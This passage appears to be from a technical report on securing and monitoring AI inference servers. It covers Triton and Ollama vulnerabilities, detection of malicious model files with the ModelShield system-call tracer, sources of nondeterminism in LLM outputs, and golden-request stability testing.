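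Intruder, a company that sells exposure scanning, tested whether servers would answer a stranger. It used certificate transparency logs, the public records of the certificates that websites use for encrypted connections, to find about two million hosts with a million exposed services. In an article it contributed to The Hacker News, Intruder says it sent the prompt "Hello" to more than 5,200 Ollama servers that listed a model. About 31% of them, or 1,600, answered. Intruder compares this with 18% in a Cisco study from September 2025 and sees an upward trend, but the difference could arise because the two companies sampled different servers.

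*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a more recent count, from September 2026, by Mysterium VPN, which sells private internet connections. The company found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints (addresses where a program accepts requests), and only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate. The other 98% were not necessarily open to everyone, because endpoints can restrict access in other ways.

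All these companies gain customers when people worry about exposed servers. That doesn't make their counts wrong, but they counted servers that attackers could use, and none of the counts shows how many of those servers attackers have used. The counts are also poor evidence about Triton, which companies typically run inside larger systems.

Operators can check whether the server is exposed by sending a request to its address from outside the company network. For a continuous check, they can compare the number of requests the gateway forwarded with the number the server received. If the gateway forwarded 5,800 requests in an hour and Triton counted 6,030 successes and failures, 230 requests bypassed the gateway. These may be golden requests or come from an internal tool, but the operator should be able to account for them.

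### Flaws in Triton and Ollama

A gateway reduces the number of people who can attack a server, but a request that passes its checks may still trigger a flaw in the software behind it. Each published flaw gets an identifier, such as CVE-2026-24207, in a public catalogue, and usually a severity score from 0 to 10.

In August 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed a chain of flaws in NVIDIA's Triton server that could let an attacker take it over without logging in. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes how the chain combined an error message that revealed an internal name, a feature that didn't check which memory a client was allowed to use, and corruption of that memory. The chain began in the Python backend, which some other backends use internally, so even operators who served no Python models could have been vulnerable. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), an entry from Spain's national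 cybersecurity institute, gives the main flaw a severity score of 8.1. NVIDIA fixed the chain in version 25.07, 81 days after Wiz reported it. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* explains that operators had to update again in September, to 25.08, because of more flaws in the same backend.

Two of the Triton flaws disclosed in 2026 score 9.8. One is an authentication bypass, which lets an attacker skip a login or key check. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24207* (2026), the attacker needs neither an account nor help from a user, and may be able to run code, change data or stop the server. The entry does not identify which of Triton's access controls fails. A gateway that checks callers itself should still keep unauthorized callers out, provided they can't reach Triton by another route.

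Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA Triton Inference Server (May 2026)* (2026) lists seven other flaws in the May bulletin that covered this one, including a milder authentication bypass. Such summaries can understate a risk. This one describes a flaw in the DALI backend, which prepares images and video, as an information leak, but NVIDIA's description in MITRE's *CVE-2026-24213* includes possible code execution. Another bypass followed in July and affects versions up to 26.04, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-47481* (2026). INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47481* (2026) gives it a score of only 6.5 but lists code execution among the possible effects.

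The other flaw with a score of 9.8 is a path traversal, in which a client supplies a file path that leads outside the folder the server should use. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-47627* (2026) reproduces NVIDIA's description, which mentions only denial of service. But the score assumes that an attacker could also read and change data, so an operator can't tell from the entry how serious the flaw is. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 26.06 along with four others, two of which might allow code execution, according to AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026). A related flaw affects a plug-in that connects Triton to MLflow, a tool for managing models. A user could read or change files outside the model repository by putting a path in a model's name, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-47487*.

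Many of the other flaws allow denial of service, where an attacker crashes the server or keeps it too busy to answer. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server EVBufferToJson Uncaught Exception Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2026) describes a typical one. Triton fails to check part of a request and can't handle the resulting error, and an attacker can exploit this without logging in. Researchers reported the flaw in September 2025, and the advisory came out in February 2026. NVIDIA's March *Security Bulletin* (2026) covers three more denial-of-service flaws, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24264* (2026) describes one in how Triton handles highly compressed data.

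Ollama's most serious recent flaw is a memory leak with a severity score of 9.1. According to The Hacker News, Ollama did not check the sizes declared in a model file, so a malformed file could make it read memory belonging to something else. That memory might contain access keys, the operator's instructions to the model, or other users' conversations. The article estimates that the flaw affects over 300,000 servers. That is many more than SentinelLABS and Censys found in 293 days, so the two figures probably measure different things.

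Two other flaws, in Ollama's Windows updater, had no fix at the time of the article. An attacker who controls the source of the updates could use these flaws to run a program whenever the user logs in. CERT Polska, which coordinated the disclosure, lists versions 0.12.10 to 0.17.5 as vulnerable, while the researcher who found the flaws says the range extends to 0.22.0.

| Flaw | Affected versions | Fixed in | Known exploitation |
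|---|---|---|---|
| Triton: the chain Wiz disclosed, August 2025 | Before 25.07 | 25.07 | None mentioned |
| Triton: three denial-of-service flaws, March 2026 | Before 26.01 | 26.01 | Not stated |
| Triton: five flaws, mostly denial of service | Before 26.02 | 26.02 | No indications |
| Triton: CVE-2026-24207, authentication bypass, May 2026 | Before 26.03 | 26.03 | None recorded on 20 May |
| Triton: CVE-2026-24264, compressed data, July 2026 | Up to 26.03 | A later version | Not stated |
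| Triton: CVE-2026-47481, authentication bypass, July 2026 | Up to 26.04 | A later version | Not stated |
| Triton: CVE-2026-47627, path traversal, August 2026 | Up to 26.05 | 26.06 | Not on the US government's list |
| Triton: further flaws, September 2026 | Up to 26.06 | A later version | Not stated |
| Ollama: CVE-2026-7482, memory leak, 2026 | Before 0.17.1 | 0.17.1 | None mentioned |

The September row comes from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026). An operator who installed 26.06 promptly in August therefore had a vulnerable server again within three weeks.

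The last column is weak evidence that nobody has used these flaws. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation of CVE-2026-24207, but it did so less than ten hours after MITRE's entry appeared. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47627* (2026) shows that the August flaw was not on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, but CISA lists a flaw only after somebody has noticed an attack. heise online's *AI Tools* found no indications of attacks using the flaws fixed in 26.02, but said it was unclear how administrators could recognise a computer that had already been attacked.

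### What each kind of flaw could leave behind

With so few documented attacks to learn from, an operator has to work out the likely evidence from what each kind of flaw does.

| Kind of flaw | Evidence it could leave | What Triton's metrics would show |
|---|---|---|
| Crash from malformed input | Exits and restarts; malformed requests in the gateway's log just before | Counters back at zero, probably without the fatal request |
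| Resource exhaustion | Memory growth, slow answers, the operating system stopping the server | Longer queues; GPU memory may not change |
| Information leak | Internal names in error messages, unusually large answers, outbound uploads | Perhaps one extra success or failure |
| Authentication bypass | Requests missing from the gateway's log; unexpected model loads | Ordinary successes, possibly under a new model name |
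| Path traversal | File paths inside requests; access to files outside the usual folders | Usually nothing |
| Code execution | New processes, outbound connections, changed files; crashes from failed attempts | Nothing that an operator can rely on |

Crashes are the easiest sign to notice, though a single crash may just be a bug. The gateway's log can help tell the difference, because it lists the requests that never got an answer. If a server handles 100 requests a second and each takes 50 milliseconds, only about five are in progress when it crashes. After two or three crashes, an operator can check whether the same client sent one of the unanswered requests each time, and then replay that client's requests on an isolated copy of the server. Some crashes stop only part of the server. Triton's Python backend runs a model's code in a separate process, so an attacker's failed attempts could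 crash that process while other models keep working.

Memory growth caused by compressed data is harder to trace to a client. Some common formats can shrink repetitive data about a thousandfold, so a one-megabyte request may expand to a gigabyte on the server. The request passes the gateway's size limit, and the expanded data fills the computer's ordinary memory, which Triton's GPU memory metric does not cover. The operator needs the operating system's memory readings for the server process, preferably every few seconds, to match a sudden jump to the requests that arrived just before it.

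After an authentication bypass, the server may handle the attacker's requests just as it would a customer's. Comparing gateway and server counts helps if the attacker went around the gateway. Model loads are a clearer signal. Under Triton's default settings, no models load after start-up, so even one request to load a model on a running server is worth investigating. People add models more often on an Ollama server, but someone exploiting the memory leak could steal the leaked data by creating a model and uploading it to an outside address. An operator who never publishes models could set an alarm for any such upload.

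Triton's metrics are least useful when the attacker wants information. Wiz's attack chain began with an error message, which might have added one to the count of failed requests. On a server that averages 20 failures a minute, neither a three-standard-deviation limit nor a cumulative sum would flag one more. If the gateway keeps error responses, the operator can search them for the names of internal memory regions, which clients never need to see. A path traversal can succeed without causing an error, and only the operating system's records would show that the server had opened a file outside its usual folders.

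### How ModelShield traces system calls

A program can open a file, start another program or use the network only through a request to the operating system, called a system call. An intruder who runs code on a server also needs system calls to do almost anything useful, and the operator can record those calls from outside the compromised program.

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) uses system calls to find malicious model files. Some file formats, such as Python's pickle, can contain instructions that run as soon as a program loads the file. Most scanners look for suspicious instructions without running them, and attackers get past these scanners by coding the same action differently or packing the file in an unusual way. The paper's tool, ModelShield, runs the model in an isolated process and records what it does.

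Loading a harmless model can produce thousands of system calls, mostly from the software around it. ModelShield separates the model's own activity in five steps:

1. It wraps the functions that load and run models in 17 machine-learning frameworks, so that it knows when each operation starts.
2. When a program calls one of these functions, the wrapper labels the current thread (a sequence of instructions within a process) with an identifier and a phase, either loading or inference.
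3. A small program inside the Linux kernel copies the label onto every system call from that thread. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running such programs safely.
4. If the thread starts another thread or process, the new one inherits the label.
5. ModelShield compares the labelled calls in each phase with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour, such as stealing data, opening a remote shell or encrypting files.

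Most patterns require several linked steps, because reading a sensitive file or opening a connection can be innocent on its own. To detect a stolen access key, ModelShield looks for a program that reads the key file, connects to an outside address and sends data over that same connection. The number of bytes sent must also be plausible for the size of the key. Base64, a common way to encode data as text, makes it about a third longer, so a 3,000-byte key might be sent as 4,000 bytes.

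### How well it works

Ali and Case tested ModelShield and several other tools on an existing set of 84 malicious and 252 harmless model files.

| Tool | Malicious files caught (of 84) | Harmless files flagged or blocked (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 |
| PickleBall | 84 | 51 |
| DynaHug | 84 | 252 |

ModelShield was the only tool without false positives, but its true-positive rate was just 56%. Of the 37 files it missed, 23 ran successfully but did nothing harmful, and 16 of those only printed text. It seems reasonable to ignore a file that prints a message, although its author could replace the message with something worse. ModelShield missed nine more files because of the test environment. Four were written for Windows, and five needed software packages that weren't installed. It caught all five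 once Ali and Case added the packages. Another four files were broken, and one contained no attack.

Zero false positives in 252 files is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, screening 100,000 harmless models would produce about 1,200 false alarms.

In another test, ModelShield detected all 29 published evasion techniques, and none of the four conventional scanners did. The test suited ModelShield well because it examines behaviour, and 25 of the samples carried the same payload, which accessed a private key. Ali and Case varied only how the file delivered that payload, which did not affect detection.

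They then scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three public sites between 25 March and 5 May 2026. ModelShield found 41 that were malicious, all among the 105,000 on Hugging Face, the most widely used of the three. Nineteen of the 41 did their harm only during inference, so a tool that watched only the loading phase would have missed them. Ali and Case describe two of the 41 as real-world malware. One opened a remote shell for its author, and people had downloaded it 108 times over three days before ModelShield found it. Its description listed about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was only 10.2 kilobytes, so comparing the two sizes would have raised suspicion. The other collected information about the computer and sent it to outside addresses.

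PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses in its screening, caught only 23 of the 41. But this comparison favours ModelShield, since all 41 were models that ModelShield had found. A fairer test covered 10,000 models that Ali and Case also ran through the conventional scanners. Those scanners raised 565 alarms, eight of them for malicious models, and ModelShield caught five of the eight. An operator could reasonably use both kinds of tool, as Ali and Case recommend, but would have to sort through many false alarms from the conventional scanners.

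The median analysis took 12.3 seconds, and 90% finished within 35.5 seconds, not counting the download. ModelScan's median was 2.3 seconds. For a company that adds a few models a week, the extra ten seconds hardly matter. Ali and Case continued scanning Hugging Face until 19 August and found 105 more malicious models among 224,164, or about one in 2,100.

### From screening to live serving

ModelShield screens models before anyone uses them, and Ali and Case didn't test it on a live server. Part of the method should transfer well, because an inference server has a narrow job. Once its models have loaded, it seldom needs to start a shell, read access keys or contact an unfamiliar address. A live monitor could therefore raise an alarm for any new process or destination, without needing 195 patterns. It could also catch payloads that screening misses. ModelShield runs each model on artificial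 inputs, which may not set off a payload that only a particular input or date would trigger.

The link between system calls and model operations would be harder to reproduce in Triton, because ModelShield wraps Python functions, while much of Triton and many of its backends use C++. Batching also means that one calculation may serve several clients. The operator could trace a system call during that calculation to the model, but would have to use the gateway's log to narrow down the possible clients whose request caused it.

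Some legitimate activity would look suspicious. Triton's Python backend starts a process when it loads a model, and a server may fetch model files from cloud storage or send traces to another machine. An operator would need to record these exceptions for each configuration and update the list after every change. The operator would also have to measure how much tracing delays live requests, because Ali and Case measured the total time to analyse a model instead.

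System calls also reveal little about what happens inside the server's memory. Once a program has set up shared memory, it can read and write there without further system calls. An attacker who used Wiz's chain only to read private data or alter answers might leave little for a system-call monitor to find. The monitor would be much more likely to catch an attacker who went on to open a shell.

ModelShield's pattern for a stolen key is complete only after the program has sent the data. That is fine on an isolated test machine with nothing worth stealing, but on a live server the key would already have been stolen. Blocking connections to unapproved addresses is safer than detecting them afterwards, and each blocked attempt still leaves a record. The block should depend on the destination and not just the port, because the malware that collected information about the computer used port 443,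 like ordinary encrypted web traffic.

### NVIDIA's deployment advice

NVIDIA warns that Triton provides no security sandbox for the code in models and backends. Its advice for production servers is mostly to limit what the server can do and who can reach it. Some of this advice also makes intrusions easier to notice, because a server that does fewer things has a clearer baseline of normal activity.

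The first measure is to keep Triton behind a gateway and away from untrusted networks. If there is no gateway, NVIDIA recommends turning on encrypted connections in which the client and server both present certificates.

Operators should keep Triton's default setting, which fixes the model repository at start-up. If the service needs dynamic updates, only trusted people should be able to load models or write to the repository. The same goes for the folders that contain backends, repository agents and caches, since Triton runs code from them too. A company that updates its models every hour can't treat each load as suspicious, but it can compare loads with its release schedule.

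Operators should also turn off interfaces they don't use. Triton can accept requests over HTTP and gRPC, and a service that needs only one can disable the other. Separate settings control the interfaces for Amazon's SageMaker and Google's Vertex AI. Triton can protect sensitive functions, such as loading models, with a shared secret, but in a custom build without the standard HTTP interface, the Vertex AI interface is unrestricted by default.

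Finally, the server should run with as few permissions as possible. Triton's prebuilt containers include a limited-permission account, triton-server, but the operator has to select it when starting the container. NVIDIA also recommends limiting the container's resources and outbound connections. If an intruder gets in anyway, these limits can produce evidence that an unrestricted server would not, such as denied file requests and failed connections.

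One piece of NVIDIA's advice conflicts with monitoring. Triton publishes metrics by default, and NVIDIA recommends turning off metrics and traces if the operator doesn't need them, to avoid capturing or exposing sensitive information. Metrics reveal the names of models and how much each one is used, and an attacker trying to exhaust the GPU's memory could use them to see how close the attack was to succeeding. But an operator who turns metrics off can no longer see the counter resets, growing queues and unfamiliar model names that can reveal several of the attacks described above.

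For most operators, it makes more sense to keep the metrics on and restrict who can read them. Triton publishes them on a separate port, so a firewall can admit only the monitoring system. That system should run on another machine, where an intruder on the server can't erase the metrics already collected. Traces need more care because they can include inputs and outputs. An operator can record only timings in normal operation and capture inputs and outputs briefly during an investigation, with a deletion date set in advance.

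## Why can a model that is not under attack answer the same request differently?

A language model may answer the same prompt differently because its operator wants varied answers, or because the server rounds numbers differently from one run to the next. The operator can easily turn off the deliberate variation but not the rounding differences, which can make a healthy server return a changed answer to a golden request.

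### Deliberate randomness

At any temperature above zero, chance affects which token the server picks. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, two runs will pick different ones 48% of the time. Each token affects those after it, so two long answers rarely match.

A server can repeat its random choices if it starts from the same seed, a number that determines all the later "random" ones. SGLang's developers describe one way to do this in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). The server adds noise to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. In the standard version of this method, the total for token *i* is

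*z*ᵢ / *T* − ln(−ln *u*ᵢ),

where *z*ᵢ is the logit, *T* is the temperature, and *u*ᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that the server calculates from the seed. Over many seeds, each token wins as often as its probability implies. With one seed, the noise is always the same, so the server picks the same token as long as the logits are the same.

Even at a temperature of zero, when there is no random draw, identical prompts often produce different texts because the logits vary slightly between runs.

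### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of significant digits and an exponent. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, gives an extreme example of the consequences:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, the 0.1 disappears because the computer can't store enough digits to distinguish 10²⁰ + 0.1 from 10²⁰. In the second, the computer cancels the large numbers before adding the 0.1, so the 0.1 remains.

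Language models commonly use BF16, a 16-bit format with much less precision than the 32-bit format FP32. The next number BF16 can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, their sum is large enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1 again. FP32 gives the same answer in either order here, but not always.

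### From a busy server to a different word

The routines that run a language model on a GPU normally avoid additions whose order depends on timing. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, for example, gives exactly the same result each time. Zhang, Ding and colleagues list some exceptions, including one way of splitting up a matrix multiplication and some ways of combining results from several GPUs. A common explanation for changing answers is still that a GPU's many processors finish in an unpredictable order and add up their results in that order. Yuan and colleagues attribute the variation partly to this kind of scheduling, but Thinking Machines Lab quotes and disputes a passage that appears in their paper.

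Thinking Machines Lab's explanation is that the server is predictable if it receives exactly the same set of requests, but no customer controls what the others send. The other requests can change an answer as follows:

1. **Load changes the batch size.** When more people use the service, the server processes each prompt alongside more of their requests.
2. **The batch size changes the order of addition.** Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate this with a GPU routine that adds four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, for each request. With only one request, the routine splits the work between two processors and calculates (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). With four requests, there is enough work to give each processor whole requests, so it calculates ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*.
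3. **The logits change slightly.** The two sums can round differently, and a language model performs a huge number of such sums for every token.
4. **One token flips.** In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model wrote a different word.
5. **The rest of the text diverges.** The model continues from the new word, so all the later predictions have a different starting point.

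Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, tested how a model's answers change with server load. They ran 350 requests through an eight-billion-parameter Llama model one at a time, then again at six requests a second, with 512 tokens per answer. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched, and some answers matched completely. After the first mismatch, most pairs of answers had almost no consecutive matching tokens.

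How the server processes the prompt can also change the answer. Many servers keep the KV cache of earlier prompts and reuse it when a new prompt begins the same way. According to *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), this reuse can change how the server groups its sums. A golden request sent twice might therefore get two different answers, even on an otherwise idle server.

### Thinking Machines Lab's experiment

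Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It collected 1,000 tokens each time and got 80 different answers. The most common answer appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random would have matched at most 7.8% of the time.

All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", both of which are true. Most of the 80 versions must have separated later, because only eight answers differed from the rest at that point.

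The company then replaced the routines that do the model's main sums with batch-invariant ones, which add a request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical, which is good evidence that batching caused the differences in this setup.

Xin and colleagues define batch invariance for the whole server. If *F* is the output for prompt *x* and seed *s*, with model *M* and deployment *D*, then

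*F*(*x*, *s*; *M*, *D*; *B*) = *F*(*x*, *s*; *M*, *D*; *B*′)

for any two states *B* and *B*′ of the batch. The deployment includes the software version, the type of GPU and the number of GPUs, so a batch-invariant server may still give a different answer after an upgrade.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the slowdown on a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. On one GPU, ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42.

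### What hardware and number formats change

Yuan and colleagues tested four models with seven or eight billion parameters, including two reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. They ran the models at a temperature of zero in twelve setups, covering every combination of two GPU types (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32.

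The table shows standard deviations across the twelve setups on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. For length, the researchers averaged the standard deviations for each problem.

| Model and measure | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning): accuracy | 9.15 points | 5.74 points | 0 |
| Same model: answer length | 9,190 tokens | 5,990 tokens | 0 |
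| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: accuracy | 1.71 points | 0 | 0 |
| Same model: answer length | 211 tokens | 48 tokens | 0 |

The paper's summary describes the largest figures as "up to 9% variation" and a difference of 9,000 tokens. These are standard deviations, so the gap between the best and worst setups was larger. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points, so the 9.15-point variation amounts to fewer than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points.

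The text of the answers varied much more than the scores. In BF16, over 90% of the reasoning model's MATH500 answers differed between at least two of the twelve setups, compared with 2.2% in FP32. FP16, a 16-bit format with slightly more precision than BF16, usually reduced the variation, but the other reasoning model's accuracy on AIME varied more in FP16 than in BF16.

Using FP32 throughout roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. It used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. Their paper also appears under the title *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

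These results mix changes of load with changes of hardware, so they probably overstate the variation on one server with fixed equipment. They are more relevant to a company that spreads requests over several kinds of GPU, or to a customer who can't see which GPU answered. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists drivers and software libraries as other possible causes of variation. It also cites research in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages across repeated runs at a temperature of zero.

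### Deterministic modes and their cost

Both vLLM and SGLang now offer modes that make a request's answer independent of the other requests in its batch. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes its mode as a beta. The mode works on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100's generation onwards and on some AMD and Intel hardware, and vLLM lists the models it has tested with it. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, SGLang's mode also covers temperatures above zero, using a default seed of 42. SGLang includes a test that operators can run to check that repeated requests all give the same answer.

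When LMSYS ran such tests in 2025, with 50 trials each, normal mode produced up to 18 different answers to the same prompt, while deterministic mode produced only one answer in each test.

Estimates of the cost vary widely:

| Measured by | Mode and setup | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | SGLang; Qwen3-8B on one H200 GPU | 24% to 55% more time |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang; 11 requests at once, one needing determinism | About 415 tokens a second instead of 931 |
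| Zhao and colleagues | vLLM; three large models | Throughput up to 74% lower |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang; Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on four H100 GPUs | 1.59 to 6.34 times the delay per token |
| Xin and colleagues | vLLM; same models and GPUs | 2.83 to 10.3 times the delay per token |

LMSYS's average slowdown for its two faster configurations was 34%. Its tests used a small model on one GPU and measured the time to finish a fixed set of 256 requests. Xin and colleagues used larger models and kept new requests arriving, so a slower server could fall behind and build up a queue, which inflates the highest ratios. The result from Gond and colleagues may also be out of date, because Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode was 1.76 times as fast in a newer version as in the version LLM-42 was built on. All three academic teams were promoting faster alternatives, so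 they had a reason to choose workloads on which the existing modes do badly.

One alternative, Gond and colleagues' LLM-42, generates text at full speed, then recalculates recent tokens in batches of a fixed size. If a token doesn't match, the server goes back to the last one that did and continues from there. More than half of requests never needed this correction. LLM-42 can check only selected requests, which would suit an operator who needs exact answers just for golden requests.

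CoRun processes each prompt alone and fills every decode batch up to a fixed size, such as 256, with dummy entries. The batch size never changes, so the server can keep its fast routines. In one test, a decode step took 19.4 milliseconds in ordinary vLLM, 88.4 in its batch-invariant mode and 32.6 with CoRun. But when the server has few requests, most of the batch is dummy entries, and CoRun can be slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

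Detent fixes only the few settings that let the batch affect which routine is chosen. Xin and colleagues report that the average delay per token with Detent is 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal delay, depending on the model and workload. But the best settings depend on the traffic. When traffic changed from short chats to long documents, one model took 4.17 times as long with the short-chat settings as with settings suited to long documents.

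Operators should test a deterministic mode before relying on it. In *Batch-invariance*, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tried the first version of vLLM's mode and found that none of the small models they tested was batch-invariant, although they did not test the model that vLLM's developers had used. In *Investigating Flaky test_eagle_dp*, a developer, monishver11, later described a vLLM test that failed intermittently on NVIDIA's L4 GPUs with the mode switched on but passed on other hardware.

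Xin and colleagues found both modes reliable on their two main models at a temperature of zero. Above zero, SGLang's seeded answers changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used a temperature of zero or a different sampling method. One customer's settings could therefore change the answer to a seeded golden request.

### Comparing outputs without false alarms

Xin and colleagues also measured how much load alone changes the answers in SGLang's normal mode. They gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at a temperature of zero, eight at a time, then 64 at a time, then all at once.

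| Across the three loads | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with any change in the text | 790 (60%) | 484 (37%) |
| Problems with a changed final answer | 33 (2.5%) | 16 (1.2%) |
| Lowest and highest accuracy | 93.7% and 94.0% | 94.6% and 94.9% |

An operator who raised an alarm for every changed text would get hundreds of false alarms from this test. Comparing only the final answers would remove most of them, but not all. If each of 50 golden requests has a 1% chance of a changed answer, at least one will change in about 39% of rounds. Requiring three changed answers before raising an alarm reduces that to about 1.4%, assuming the changes are independent. They may not be, because the same unusual load could affect all 50 requests.

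Accuracy is the steadiest of these measures because answers that change from wrong to right tend to offset those that change from right to wrong. For the same reason, an accuracy check can miss a substituted model that gets a different set of problems wrong but about the same number.

Operators should record how busy the server was when it answered each golden request. A baseline recorded on a quiet night may not match answers given at midday. A resource-exhaustion attack could also change many answers by enlarging batches. Without a record of the load, an operator might conclude that someone had tampered with the model.

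When a deterministic mode works, changes in traffic no longer affect the answers, so an exact comparison is useful. The operator can compare the tokens' probabilities as well as the text, as Xin and colleagues did for the first 16 tokens of each answer. This can reveal a change in the model that is too small to alter any word. A mismatch could still come from a new driver or a different GPU, so the operator needs a new baseline after changing either one.

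Running the golden requests on a separate deterministic server would avoid slowing down customers' requests, but it would check only that server's copy of the model. If the copy that customers use does not run in a deterministic mode, the operator needs a test that allows for normal variation in its answers.

Conventional models need less allowance for this variation. A fraud model might score the same transaction 0.731204 in one batch and 0.731198 in another, but there are no later tokens for the difference to affect. A small tolerance is usually enough for comparing scores. The decision to block a payment could still flip if the score is almost exactly at the threshold, so golden transactions should have scores well away from it.

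## What does inference-stability testing involve in production?

"Inference stability" has no standard meaning. Engineers use it for anything from repeatable answers to servers that run for weeks without a restart. A practical definition has three parts: the model keeps giving acceptable answers to the same requests, the service stays fast and available, and one user's requests don't interfere with another's. A server can have any of these without the others, so each needs its own tests.

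### Golden requests

In the basic stability test, the operator sends a fixed set of requests, called golden requests, to the live server every few minutes and checks each answer against a rule. For a fraud model, the rule may be that the score stays within 0.001 of the recorded one. A language model's wording can change with the server's load even when nothing is wrong, so its golden requests should have short answers that a program can check, such as the result of an arithmetic problem. A person or another model has to grade open-ended answers, and graders make mistakes.

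The test requests should resemble real traffic in prompt length, language and settings, and should pass through the gateway as customers' requests do. They also have to bypass the response cache, and each needs a time limit so that a stall counts as a failure even if the server reports no error.

Golden requests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. Operators can widen the test by making small, harmless changes to other inputs, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. For example, adding a penny to a £40 purchase should rarely turn an approved payment into a blocked one. An operator could make this change to 1,000 recorded transactions and count how many decisions flip. A few may flip even in a healthy tree model, because its scores move in steps. But if two flipped with the old version and 40 flip with the new one, the new version is less stable. For a language model, the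 operator can reword a question or reorder the options in a multiple-choice test and check that the final answer stays the same.

### How many golden requests are enough?

Suppose a fault affects a share *p* of requests at random, and the operator sends *n* independent golden requests. The probability that the fault affects at least one of them is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p*, the chance that a single request hits the fault, is 0.8%, then the chance that 100 golden requests hit it at least once is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. A 95% chance takes ln(0.05) / ln(0.992), or about 370 requests.

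Even then, the operator may not notice the fault. If only one affected answer in ten is visibly wrong, the number of requests needed rises to about 3,700. Healthy servers also fail some golden requests. If 1% normally fail and the fault raises this to 1.8%, the operator needs about 2,300 requests for a 95% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

The assumption of independence is a bigger problem than the numbers. Suppose the fault affects only prompts of more than 100,000 tokens, which make up 0.8% of traffic. If all the golden requests are short, none will detect the fault, however many the operator sends. They will also miss a fault confined to one pool of hardware if they always go to another. Some load balancers keep sending a client to the same server, so 100 golden requests from one client may test a single machine 100 times.

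The remedy is to test each group of servers and each type of request separately. If the 0.8% comes from one server in 125 that gets every request wrong, sending a golden request directly to each server is certain to find it. Four kinds of hardware, three regions and five ranges of prompt length already make 60 groups, but a fault that is rare overall is often common within its group, so a few requests per group may be enough. If the fault affects half of a group's requests, five golden requests have a 97% chance of detecting it.

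### Testing a new version

Some faults are easy to catch before a model reaches customers. TensorFlow Extended (TFX), Google's toolkit for building machine-learning pipelines, does this with a component called InfraValidator. According to TensorFlow's *The InfraValidator TFX Pipeline Component*, it starts a real model server in a sandbox, an environment isolated from production, and tries to load the new model. LOAD_ONLY mode tests only loading, while LOAD_AND_QUERY mode also sends sample requests and checks that they succeed. TensorFlow's examples allow 60 seconds for loading and send ten requests.

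Like Triton's warmup, InfraValidator does not check whether the model's answers are right. A separate component, Evaluator, evaluates the model's quality. According to TensorFlow's *The Pusher TFX Pipeline Component*, Pusher, which releases models, relies on Evaluator's approval, while InfraValidator's approval is optional but recommended.

The sandbox needs the same server program, settings and hardware as production, but InfraValidator does not check that they match. Retries can also hide an unreliable model. With three attempts, a model that fails to load half the time would pass about 88% of the time. InfraValidator accepts only TensorFlow's SavedModel format, so operators with other models have to build their own version. They can start a spare server with the production settings, load the new model, send it the golden requests and check the answers, which InfraValidator does not do.

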